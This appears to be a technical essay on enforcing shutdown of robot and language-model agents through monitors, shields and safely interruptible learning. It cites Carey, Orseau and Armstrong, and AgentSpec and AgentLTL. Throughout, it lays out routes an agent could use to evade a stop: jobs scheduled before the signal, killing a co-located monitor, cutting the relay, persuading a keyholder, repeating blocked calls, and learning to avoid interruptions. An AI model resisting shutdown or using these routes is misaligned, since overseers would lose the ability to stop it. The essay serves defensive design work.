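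1. Take an infinite run that satisfies the formula. If signals stop arriving at some point, every log that extends past the halt answering the last of them is compliant. If signals keep arriving forever, the robot halts infinitely often, and every log that ends with a halt is compliant. Either way there are infinitely many compliant logs.
2. Take an infinite run that violates the formula. Some arrival never gets a halt, and from that step on no log is compliant. Only finitely many are.

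The unbounded halting rule, for which no monitor can ever reach a verdict, is a renewal property, so in theory an edit automaton can enforce it. After the signal, the monitor holds back and stores the agent's commands. If the agent eventually issues a halt, the monitor releases them all, ending with the halt. Otherwise they never reach the motors. This is reasonable for actions that can wait, such as the steps of a purchase that should go through completely or not at all. With the robot, it would send an hour's worth of driving commands to the wheels in one batch, long after the supervisor pressed the button. The method also assumes that the monitor can delay actions without affecting the program, but the agent's next command depends on where the last one took the robot.

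The simpler method is to end the program as soon as the signal arrives, which makes the formula true if the machine stops too. This doesn't contradict Schneider's limit, because theories of enforcement usually also require the monitor to leave already compliant runs alone, a condition known as *transparency*. An agent that works for another hour and then halts satisfies G(arrive → F halted), so a monitor that stops it at once violates transparency. I can't think of a supervisor who would mind, because she wanted the rule with a deadline, and any run that meets the deadline also satisfies the rule without one. For shutdown, the extra powers of an edit automaton are useful because they let the monitor brake, while the larger class of enforceable properties adds little.

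### What the guarantee rests on

If all this works, halting no longer depends on the agent's cooperation. Once the signal arrives, the monitor enforces the same deadline whether the agent would report a fault or hide it to avoid shutdown, whether or not it has a utility function, and even if it has misunderstood the supervisor's instruction. This assumes that the monitor sees the signal, controls every relevant action, is out of the agent's reach and is correct. Security engineers call a component that meets the last three conditions a *reference monitor*.

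To receive the signal, the monitor needs its own wire from the button, for the same reason the recorder did. It then no longer matters whether the signal reaches the agent. The worst choice would be to let the agent report the signal to the monitor, because shutdown would again depend on the agent's cooperation.

A monitor can easily control every action of the wheels, because all the motor commands can go through one cable. But the definition of "halted" also covers starting programs and sending messages, and an agent on an ordinary computer has many ways to do both. Suppose that at noon the agent schedules a job on the warehouse server for midnight, and at one o'clock the monitor ends the agent's process. The monitor stopped everything that passed through it after the signal, but the job still runs because the agent scheduled it before the signal, on another machine.

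The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor. If the monitor runs as a second process on the same computer, under the same user account, the agent can probably end it with one command. The monitor should run on separate hardware, or at least under an account that the agent has no rights over.

Anyone can check that the four-state machine is correct by reading it. Errors are more likely in the parts around it, such as the code that turns a wheel sensor reading into "halted", or the clock that decides when a step has passed. Even a monitor with no errors can enforce the wrong formula. For example, if the definition of "halted" leaves out messages, the monitor will let the agent keep writing to the supervisor after the stop.

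### The argument for a small module

Despite these assumptions, there is a good argument for relying on a monitor rather than on the agent's judgement. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework proposed by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent is unsure what its human wants and learns from what the human does. Such an agent has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction even if no code requires it to, because the instruction is evidence that carrying on would be bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this reason can vanish if the programmers have made a mistake.

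His example is a small game. The agent can take a safe action, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. An agent with this error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever instructions the human gives. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores that too.

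Carey then hard-codes the agent to shut down whenever the human says so, which he treats as equivalent to a button that overrides the agent's choice. The human can now order the safe action and then a shutdown. A correct agent earns 1 and a faulty one is stopped at 0, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The override works even though the agent is still just as wrong about what is valuable.

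From this Carey argues that a shutdown button is for when everything else has failed. Some part of the system has to work for the button to work, but the button should work even if there is a critical error in the agent's prior beliefs, its reward function or the way it classifies actions. He wants a small, simple module, ideally with code that people could rigorously verify, that shuts the system down even if the programmers made large errors elsewhere. The halting monitor fits this description well. I think the case for it is stronger for today's language-model agents than for the agents in Carey's game, since nobody can inspect a language model for a wrong sign.

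The same paper also shows where the override stops helping. Carey gives the faulty agent a path that avoids the state in which the human can shut it down. The agent takes this path, and the average loss is again 2.5. He tries to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown by rewarding the agent for shutting down. If the reward is large, the agent shuts down even when it is working properly, and the human gains nothing. If the reward equals what the agent expects to get by continuing, small gains or losses decide the outcome. An agent that would lose a little by avoiding the button lets itself be shut down, but one that would gain a little by using the button's parts for something else does not.

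Carey's specification therefore has three parts, which should hold even if much of the rest of the system is wrong: a small verified module can override the agent's actions; the agent has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module; and the agent has some small incentive to keep the module. He thinks it feasible to describe such systems within CIRL, but he doesn't construct one. A monitor can supply the first part. The other two depend on the agent, which is large and unverified, so the module doesn't entirely remove the need to rely on the agent. Engineers can partly compensate by making the agent unable to tamper with the monitor, for instance by locking the monitor in a steel box. That may be enough for a robot that can only drive and lift. It is less reassuring if the agent can write to the technician who has the key, because it might persuade the technician to open the box.

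With a monitor, the fact "intact" also depends on whether the monitor's own wire, sensors and clock, the computer it runs on, and the switch it uses to cut off the agent all keep working.

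## Stop rules in monitors for language-model agents

If a language model drives the robot, it acts through *tool calls*, which are short structured texts such as `drive(bay=4)` that name a function and its arguments. A runtime program reads each call, executes it and returns the result to the model. A monitor can check each call before the runtime executes it, because until then the call has no effect on the wheels or the warehouse server. Since 2025, several research groups have built such monitors, with rule languages that can express a stop rule.

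### What the monitors observe and how they respond

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule three parts: an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. The event can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in the observed state of the world, or the end of the task. The monitor hooks into LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, and checks the rules before an action, after its result, and when the agent finishes. If every condition holds, the monitor can ask the user for permission, make the model re-examine its plan, carry out an action the rule specifies, or stop the agent. It stops the agent by replacing the planned action with the one that ends the task.

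Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, define an event as a tool call with its arguments, its output and selected facts about the state of the tools just before the call. Their system, Agent-C, intervenes earlier than AgentSpec, while the model is still generating its output. A solver (a program that searches for a way to make a formula true) checks whether the log, with the new call added, could still be extended to satisfy the rules. If not, Agent-C discards the call and samples another. It can back up to the start of the call with an open-weight model, but must resubmit the whole prompt with a commercial one. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error message instead.

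*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a solver, but applies it to a complete call that is waiting for execution. VIGIL turns raw calls into typed events and tracks the same file or value across events, so it can enforce a rule such as "validate this result before another tool uses it". If a call would break a rule, VIGIL blocks it and identifies the events responsible, and the deployment can then roll back, replan or ask a person. If a rule requires something to happen later, VIGIL evaluates it only when the run ends.

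The language closest to the formulas used so far is AgentLTL. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, extend LTL with variables for data such as file names, and record each call's tool, arguments, result and position in the log. The monitor checks a call before execution and has four possible responses:

- **Tolerate**: log a warning and execute the call.
- **Block-and-warn**: refuse the call and warn the agent.
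- **Soft-block**: refuse the call, and end the run after a set number of violations.
- **Hard stop**: refuse the call and end the run at once.

Alamdari and colleagues' monitor receives every input and output of the system, including messages as well as tool calls. A *labeler*, which may itself be a language model, decides which basic facts hold at each step. The monitor then uses a technique called progression to rewrite the LTL formula as the condition that the rest of the run must satisfy. After a stop message, for example, the rewritten formula includes "save state only, until restart". Another component estimates the risk of a future violation, and a third can change the agent's next input or replace its output.

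Responses that block or replace a call and let the run continue need the powers of an edit automaton.

### One stop rule in two languages

The rule must forbid every tool call except saving state after a stop message, until restart. The supervisor's message is not a tool call, so most of these systems do not log it automatically. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem with customers' approvals, and added a tool, `action_confirmed`, that only records the approval in the log. But the agent makes the tool calls, so logging a stop message this way would require the agent to report its own stop signal. The warehouse example instead assumes that a program outside the agent writes `stop` and `restart` into the log when the supervisor sends them.

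In the style of AgentSpec, the rule is:

```
rule @stop_until_restart
trigger
    before_action
check
    stop_active
    !is_save_state
enforce
    invoke_action(save_state)
    stop
end
```

The trigger covers every action, so the rule needs no list of forbidden tools. Developers have to supply the two conditions as Python functions. `stop_active` searches the log for a stop with no later restart, so the "until" is in the Python code, not the rule language. The response saves the state and then ends the run, much as a category 1 stop brings a machine to rest before cutting the power. With `stop` alone, an agent would lose its work if its first call after the message was forbidden.

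In the style of AgentLTL, the rule is a single formula:

**G(isStop → ((isStop ∨ isSave) W isRestart))**

Every log entry is a call or one of the two inserted events, so "no call except saving" becomes "every entry is a save". The formula also allows isStop because the formula applies to the stop entry itself and the supervisor may send a second stop.

Here isStop, isSave and isRestart have to be custom predicates that look at the current position in the log. AgentLTL's built-in predicate Called(t) looks at the whole log and is true at every position if tool t occurs anywhere. Someone might therefore write

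G(Called(stop) → (Called(save_state) W Called(restart)))

and get a formula that any log with one save in it satisfies. The agent could save its state once and drive for the rest of the shift. The formula looks like the English rule, and only a reader who knows how AgentLTL evaluates Called would notice the mistake.

The table applies the two correct versions to a short log.

| Step | Log entry | AgentSpec rule | AgentLTL formula |
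|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `drive(bay=4)` | call allowed | satisfied so far |
| 2 | `stop`, inserted from outside | no check | satisfied so far |
| 3 | `save_state()` | call allowed | satisfied so far |
| 4 | `send_message(supervisor)` | state saved, run ended | violated if the call goes through |
| 5 | `restart`, inserted from outside | run already over | satisfied if the monitor blocked step 4 |
| 6 | `drive(bay=4)` | run already over | satisfied if the monitor blocked step 4 |

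Under the AgentSpec rule, somebody has to start a new run from the saved state after step 4. Under AgentLTL, the outcome depends on the response the developers chose. A hard stop ends the run, and a soft-block refuses the message but lets the agent try something else. Block-and-warn refuses the message once, but if the agent's next call uses the same tool and arguments, the monitor treats it as a deliberate override and executes it. That may be sensible when a rule could be wrong about an unusual case, but here it lets the agent get past the stop rule by repeating the call.

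Both versions allow an agent to keep saving its state forever, because neither sets a deadline. They also permit calls to `save_state` without checking what is saved or where. If this tool accepts any file path and any content, the agent can use it to write a script that the warehouse server will run later. The exception therefore needs limits on the location, size and number of saves.

Agent-C could read a stop flag directly from the state of the tools, without a log entry. But Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes this state, and a stop flag is useful only if the supervisor can change it at any moment. If she sets it just after the monitor has read it, one more call goes through. Any monitor that checks a call before executing it has this gap unless the runtime checks the flag again at the moment of execution.

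### What the experiments measured

The experiments with AgentSpec, Agent-C and AgentLTL did not include a shutdown rule, and neither Li and colleagues nor Alamdari and colleagues report a main finding about shutdown. The results show how well monitors enforce other rules, so they are not evidence that an agent accepts shutdown. An agent that always checks a customer's identity, for example, may still resist being turned off.

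Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control household robots and drive cars. The coding agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, and tried to run code in 422 cases. Hand-written rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers, acting as the user who inspects flagged programs, let 58 of them through as harmless. Of the 89 programs that the rules did not flag, 58 came from two categories in which the agent had not written the bug that the instruction asked for. The household agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without AgentSpec and none with AgentSpec, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The cars obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios.

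OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for the coding agent that caught 87% of the risky programs. The rules missed some of the others because they protected only the files named in the examples o1 had seen. A stop rule written this way could list the forbidden tools the model knows about and miss one that the warehouse adds later.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The set has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and they added 34 in which the customer wants something that the company's policy forbids. With Agent-C, the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. They also prove that Agent-C lets through only calls that keep the log compliant, so the 100% results mostly confirm that the program works as designed.

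The share of tasks that the agents completed correctly and within the policy is more informative. It rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The abstract of the conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives lower values, 66.1% to 69.3% and 61.0% to 64.3%, but the gain is still about three points for each model. The gain was much larger for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, from 25.5% to 53.3%. With the same model, AgentSpec reached 37.4% on the retail tasks but did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks.

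Elkoussy and Perez tested AgentLTL on artificial workflows in which an agent must call simple arithmetic tools in a prescribed order that includes loops and branches. They ran each of seven models 360 times per setting. The score is the weighted share of constraints that the log satisfies, so 1 means full compliance.

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
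| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved the score of five models. Soft-block was the worst setting for three models in the table, although Elkoussy and Perez write that it was the worst for four. They attribute its poor results to the fact that a run can't recover from its violations once the monitor has ended it. A log that breaks off early also lacks calls that the workflow required, and the score counts these as failures. Under a stop rule, however, the supervisor wants the run to end early. The table therefore doesn't help in choosing a response for shutdown, and the experiments didn't include the most obvious candidate, the hard stop.

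Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state, a problem similar to cutting a machine's power while it is holding a pallet in the air.

In a test on 152 labelled runs of real agents, VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violating runs, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Li and colleagues also ran it on 216 executions of published *skills*, packages of instructions and tools for agents, and confirmed violations in 34 of them. Missing about one violation in 24 may be tolerable for a customer-service rule. For a stop rule, much of the risk of missed violations can be avoided because the monitor needs to recognise only three kinds of event, and the supervisor's console can supply two of them directly.

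An alternative to checking a temporal formula is to show the log to another language model and ask whether the agent obeyed. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with their own method, in which a language model only labels the individual events and LTL progression does the temporal reasoning. Even with small models as labelers, their method matched or beat judges built on the most capable models. In controlled experiments, language models became markedly less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules and basic facts grew. The distance between events matters for a stop rule because the supervisor may send the stop at step 40 and the agent may make a forbidden call at step 4,000. The formula only has to record that a stop is in force, however long ago it arrived.

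The labeler remains a weak point. If the supervisor writes "let's leave it there for today" and the labeler doesn't count this as a stop, the formula is vacuously true. A button, or a fixed command that ordinary software can recognise, avoids the problem.

Blocking individual calls also doesn't ensure that an agent does its job safely. In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes after a refusal. Dantas and colleagues call this effect the "verifier tax" and note that the finding rests on one study and needs replication. The Agent-C results, also from τ-bench, conflict with this finding, so the effect probably depends a good deal on the rules, the model and what happens after a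 refusal.

After a stop message, a monitor can leave tasks unfinished without this counting against it, because the supervisor has asked for the work to stop. The greater concern is a soft-block, which tells the agent that a call is forbidden but lets it continue, so it can look for an action that the monitor does not cover. This is a reason to end the run at the first forbidden call after a stop.

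### What a log of tool calls leaves out

When the model in Agent-C produces ordinary text instead of a tool call, the text goes to the user and the session ends. The text is not an event, so after a stop message the agent could write to the supervisor that a pallet will fall unless she restarts the robot at once. The agent would still satisfy the stop rule, although the definition of "halted" includes sending no messages. Developers can close this gap by routing all text through a `send_message` tool, as in step 4 of the example, so that the monitor can block it.

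Before the stop, however, the rule has to allow messages, since the agent needs to report faults and ask questions. The log contains the text of these messages but not their effect on the supervisor. A labeler like the one Alamdari and colleagues use could classify a message as misleading, but the verdict would then depend on how accurately the labeler classifies English text, and LTL would not make it more reliable.

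When an agent starts work on an outside service, like the job scheduled for midnight on the warehouse server, the log records only the call that started it, so the monitor has no later call to block. Scripts cause the same problem on the agent's own computer. AgentSpec treats a whole Python program as one action and inspects its source code before it runs, so a program that leaves a background process running may look like a single finished step. Li and colleagues state that VIGIL cannot observe computation inside an opaque script. If helper programs make their own tool calls, those calls need to be recorded in the agent's log or a separate one.

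The logs of Agent-C and AgentLTL also record the order of calls but not their times, so AgentLTL's "within k steps", like any deadline counted in commands, doesn't limit how much time passes. Long calls also weaken the stop rule, even though it has no deadline. Suppose `drive(bay=4)` takes two minutes and the stop message arrives after ten seconds. The monitor approved the call before it began and checks nothing until the next call, so the robot keeps driving for another 110 seconds.

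This delay is less of a problem in AgentSpec's version for cars, because its rules can also react to changes in the surroundings, such as a vehicle less than ten metres ahead. In the warehouse, the developers could limit each drive command to two seconds. The agent would then need sixty calls to reach bay 4, and a stop message would wait at most two seconds for the next check.

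## A shield that keeps a timely stop possible

To guarantee a stop within two steps, a shield has to block the command that takes the robot to speed 3, even when nobody has pressed the button and perhaps nobody ever will. Engineers work out which commands to block by treating the agent's future as a game against its surroundings.

### How to compute a shield

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed shields for hardware too complicated to verify. In one example, a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road must keep both lights red whenever a sensor reports an approaching emergency vehicle. The shield is a small circuit that reads the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break this or another critical rule. The lights must show something at every tick of the clock, so the shield has to correct the output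 at once and, unlike Schneider's monitors, cannot halt the controller. Such a shield could replace the robot's "speed up" with "brake", but the monitor would still have to end the agent's process.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent finds out by trial and error which actions earn reward. They compute the shield from a safety property and a coarse model of the environment:

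1. Turn the property into a machine like the four-state monitor, which tracks how close the run is to a violation.
2. Write a model of the environment that covers everything it might do after each action.
3. Combine the two into a game. In every step the environment picks an input, the agent then picks an action, and the two choices determine the next state.
4. Remove the states in which the run has already violated the property.
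5. Remove every state in which the environment has an input that leaves the agent only actions leading to removed states. Repeat this until nothing more drops out.

The states that remain form the *winning region*, from which the agent can satisfy the property forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows any action that leads to a state in this region, and it needs no information about how the agent chooses.

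The repeated removal makes a shield act early. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, the agent controls the inflow of a 100-litre water tank. While the valve is open, up to two litres flow in each second, and there may be no outflow. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because six more litres could flow in before the agent can close it again.

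A shield that blocked every action would also prevent violations, so Alshiekh and colleagues require *minimum interference*. They prove that for every action the shield blocks, there is some environment that fits the model in which taking that action would create a nonzero chance of a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden action with an allowed one after it chooses. The second arrangement also works for an agent that has finished training.

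### The robot's game

With four speeds and a relay that is either connected or disconnected, the warehouse robot has eight running states. The rule is

**G(press → F<sub>≤2</sub> halted)**

To keep the game small, we assume a connected relay passes the signal on within the same step. The button sends a single pulse, which is lost if the relay is disconnected. In each step, the environment first presses the button or leaves it alone. The agent then speeds up by one level, holds its speed, brakes by one level, disconnects the relay or reconnects it.

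After a signal arrives, the agent can only speed up, hold its speed or brake. When the wheels stop, the monitor ends the agent's process, and the robot counts as halted. If the robot is at speed 0 but no signal has arrived, it still counts as running.

The game has thirteen states. Eight are the running states, and three are *stopping* states, in which the signal has arrived, one step is left and the robot is at speed 1, 2 or 3. The other two are *halted* and *violated*. A press while the relay is disconnected leads straight to *violated*, because nothing can halt the robot within the next two steps.

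The removal starts with *violated* and then takes three passes:

- **First pass.** The stopping states at speeds 2 and 3 drop out, because the robot will still be moving at the deadline even if it brakes. All four disconnected states drop out too. The environment presses, the pulse gets lost, and no action of the agent helps.
- **Second pass.** The running state with speed 3 and a connected relay drops out. If the environment presses, the agent's best reply is to brake, and this leads to the stopping state at speed 2, which the first pass removed.
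- **Third pass.** Nothing drops out. From speed 2 the robot can brake to 1 and then to 0, just in time, and at lower speeds it has a step to spare.

Three of the eight running states remain: speeds 0, 1 and 2, each with the relay connected. The table below lists the commands the shield allows, omitting those that change nothing, such as braking at speed 0.

| State | Nobody presses | The supervisor presses |
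|---|---|---|
| Speed 0, connected | speed up, hold | speed up, hold |
| Speed 1, connected | speed up, hold, brake | hold, brake |
| Speed 2, connected | hold, brake | brake |
| Stopping, speed 1, one step left | brake | brake |

Minimum interference has an odd effect in the first row, where a robot that is standing still when the supervisor presses may set off at speed 1, as long as it brakes at the next step. Preventing this requires changing the rule, for example by adding that the robot may not speed up after a press.

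The table never lists "disconnect", even though the rule doesn't mention the relay. A run without a press satisfies the rule even if the robot cuts its wire at step 10, but the shield blocks the cut because the press may come at step 11. Bloem and colleagues make the same point with a small automaton. One of its states is safe, but the next input determines whether the run then enters an unsafe one, so the shield has to correct the output that would lead to the safe state.

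The shield bans disconnecting the relay only because the model allows a press at any time. If the engineers instead model the night as a time when nobody presses, because the supervisor has gone home, all eight running states are safe for most of the night. The shield then lets the agent disconnect the relay and drive at speed 3, provided that it reconnects and slows down before morning. Treating the press as a free input also means that the model cannot represent an agent that makes presses rarer, a problem discussed in a later section.

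The choice of basic fact matters just as much. If the rule uses *arrive* instead of *press*, the shield keeps seven of the eight running states and excludes only speed 3 with a connected relay. When the robot drives at speed 3 with an open relay, the shield refuses the command "reconnect".

### Where the model and the warehouse differ

The shield's guarantee is a theorem about the game, and the warehouse can depart from the game in several ways.

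The game gives the agent five commands, but the real agent can also start helper programs and send messages. If a helper program opens the relay, or the robot drives a pallet over the wire, the model represents this only as the robot holding its speed. Engineers can have the shield refuse every command that the model doesn't list. This is practical for a motor controller with a handful of commands, but much less so for an agent that writes its own scripts, because the model would have to cover what each script does.

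The relay may also break by itself. If the engineers add "the relay sticks" to the environment's moves, the environment can break the relay at one step and press the button at the next. Then no running state can guarantee a timely stop, so no shield exists. The engineers have to assume that the relay never fails by itself, or change the hardware so that a dead wire stops the robot.

If the model's dynamics are wrong, the shield can stop restricting the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues count any departure from the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. Suppose a signal arrives at speed 2, the agent brakes, and the wheels slip on a wet floor. The next reading still shows speed 2, which the model rules out. A shield built exactly to their construction then allows every action, including "speed up", even though the supervisor needs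 the agent to brake. A sensible implementation would brake whenever the readings stop fitting the model.

The engineers can also model slipping as a move by the environment. If slipping can cancel one braking command per stop, the robot needs one spare step, which rules out speed 2 and leaves two running states. If slipping can cancel any number of braking commands, only speed 0 remains, and the shield keeps the robot still forever.

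The third difficulty is partial observation. The game lets the agent see the environment's input before it acts, which can make a state look safer than it is. Suppose the button latches, so that the signal gets through as soon as the relay closes again. At speed 1 with a disconnected relay, the agent in the game sees the press, reconnects at once and brakes at the next step, just meeting the deadline. The disconnected states at speeds 0 and 1 therefore stay in the winning region, and the shield lets the agent drive with an open relay. But in the warehouse, the open relay keeps the agent from seeing the press. The shield can force a timely reconnection only if it has its own wire from the button.

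Researchers have extended shields to partially observable environments, as Pranger and Könighofer (2026) note in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Someone would still have to specify in the model that an open relay hides the button press.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

If ruling out every possible violation means that the robot may never move, engineers can settle for making violations unlikely. Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy, a software library, computes such shields. The model now gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′. The *risk* of an action is the probability that the run eventually violates the property if the agent takes this action and then behaves as safely as it can:

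**risk(s, a) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s, a, s′) · p<sub>min</sub>(s′)**

Here p<sub>min</sub>(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any behaviour can achieve from s′ (within the remaining steps, if the property has a time limit). The shield allows an action if its risk is at or below a threshold the user sets. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones, which is a better fallback for a slipping robot than allowing everything.

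Suppose each braking command fails with probability 0.1, and the supervisor may press at the worst moment. At speed 1 the robot misses the deadline only if two commands in a row fail, which has probability 0.01. At speed 2 both commands have to work, so it misses with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With a threshold of 0.05, the value in one of Pranger and Könighofer's code examples, the shield keeps the robot at speed 1 or below. A threshold of 0.2 would also allow speed 2.

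Giving the press a probability as well undoes the ban on disconnecting. Suppose the brakes are perfect again and past shifts suggest a press at one step in a thousand. Disconnecting the relay now has a risk of 0.1%, because the definition assumes that the agent reconnects it at the next opportunity, so only a press before then is lost. Keeping it disconnected for another step has the same risk. With a threshold of 5%, the shield allows both every time. It allows speed 3 for the same reason, so it allows all eight running states again. Yet an agent that leaves the relay disconnected for 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of missing at least one press.

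The threshold limits the risk of each action but not of the whole run. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the total risk with a *violation budget*, the probability of a violation that the shield may still permit over the rest of the run. The shield allows a choice only if the expected budget afterwards, in the worst case, is no larger than the current one. A violation uses up a budget of 1. With a starting budget of 5%, the agent could leave the relay disconnected for about 51 steps in all.

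That is a real bound, but few supervisors would want to allow those 51 steps. It is better to keep the press as the environment's free choice and assign probabilities only to things like the brakes. TempestPy supports this, since its models can combine random events with moves by an opponent. If the opponent may press at any step, the risk of disconnecting is 1.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues mainly address a different problem, that engineers seldom know the true probabilities. Their method samples the environment and computes, for each unknown probability, a set of values that contains the true one with a stated confidence. It then builds the shield for the worst values in these sets. Suppose the robot's logs show that braking fails between 5% and 15% of the time. A shield that assumes a 10% failure rate calculates a 19% risk at speed 2 and allows that speed under a 20% threshold. If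 the true rate is 15%, the risk is about 28%. The robust shield therefore blocks speed 2 until more data narrow the range.

In the experiments, shields built from single estimates could violate the required safety level. The robust shields guaranteed that level, and the agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew. The stated confidence is less reliable if the samples come from a dry floor and the robot later works on a wet one.

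Brakes also wear out. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that adapt while the system runs, for instance when an actuator fails or a user adds a requirement. Such a shield would lower the robot's top speed when its brakes weaken, without a full redesign. But adapting the shield can't help if the robot is already driving too fast for its weakened brakes when the supervisor presses the stop button.

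These shields also enforce liveness properties by shifting the agent's choices towards whatever the property requires "eventually". Users can change a parameter during the run to set how strong the shift is. In one demonstration, a robot collecting rewards on a grid visits certain cells more or less often depending on this parameter. This approach suits a requirement to charge a battery at some point, but not a requirement to stop, because the supervisor wouldn't want a setting that trades halting against reward. A requirement to stop by a deadline should go in the safety part of the rule, which does not depend on the parameter.

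Few reinforcement learning projects have used shields, which Pranger and Könighofer attribute to a lack of convenient tools and the work of modelling. TempestPy removes much of the first obstacle by connecting shields to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments. It can also generate models automatically for one family of small grid worlds. For anything else, engineers have to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. If this function returns "connected" whenever the relay's sensor gives no reading, the agent may be driving with an open relay while the shield treats the state as safe.

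### What an agent learns from being overridden

During training, a shield may override the agent thousands of times, and Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to assign reward when it does. The agent can receive a penalty for the action it proposed, or it can credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. A penalized agent may learn to avoid forbidden actions, though nothing guarantees that it will. An agent that gets the replacement's reward has no reason to avoid them, because the shield always substitutes a harmless action. It might send "disconnect" at every other step and do no damage until somebody switches the shield off. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

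A worse outcome would be an agent that learns to keep people from overriding it. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats this as a subproblem of corrigibility, which is to ensure that an agent people interrupt does not learn to avoid future interruptions.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) also uses a warehouse robot as an example. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The designers wanted the robot to prioritize the outdoor work, but the interruptions make that work look less rewarding than it is, so the robot may learn to stay indoors.

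Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Both rules that Orseau and Armstrong compare keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step the agent moves the estimate towards a target, which consists of the reward r just earned plus the value of the next state s′, discounted by a factor γ:

- **Q-learning**: r + γ · max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′), which uses the best action in the next state.
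- **Sarsa**: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

In another of their examples, γ is 0.5 and the agent has two options in the first state. It can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 and move on to a second state, where it can earn 1 again. Without interruptions, moving on is worth 2 and staying forever is worth 1.8. But in the second state, an interruption can force the agent to take an action that earns 0 immediately and is worth 1 in the long run.

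Suppose the agent has learned the correct values and an interruption occurs. The Q-learning target for moving on is still 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the best action in the second state is as good as before. The Sarsa target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because the forced action counts as the agent's next one. If interruptions are frequent, Sarsa comes to prefer the first state, where nobody can interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by changing the update after an interruption to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

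Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the difference with two neural-network agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their simulated robot has to pass through a narrow corridor, where an interruption stops it half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. It can prevent the interruption by taking a detour over a button. A2C, which learns from its own behaviour as Sarsa does, learned to use the button, while Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, did not.

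Rainbow's result depended on recording "up" when the interruption replaced the command "left" with "up". If Rainbow had recorded "left" instead, it would have associated the ordinary way through the corridor with getting stuck. Alshiekh and colleagues give two ways of accounting for an override, and both attribute its result to the action that the agent proposed. This may be reasonable when that action is dangerous in itself. But when someone presses the stop button, the proposed action may be ordinary driving, and the agent could learn to avoid the places where people press the button.

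Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* when its own policy, despite the interruptions, approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Their proof for Q-learning assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. It also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and in the robot's game without a shield, those actions include disconnecting the relay.

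Interruptions that always took effect could prevent this exploration, so a press must sometimes fail during training. In one of their schedules, a press takes effect on the agent's n-th visit to a state with probability 1 − c/√n. With c = 1, a press fails with probability 1/10 on the hundredth visit and 1/100 on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes failures rarer but never rules them out. These failures are acceptable in a simulator, but they violate the halting rule, which requires the agent to halt after every press.

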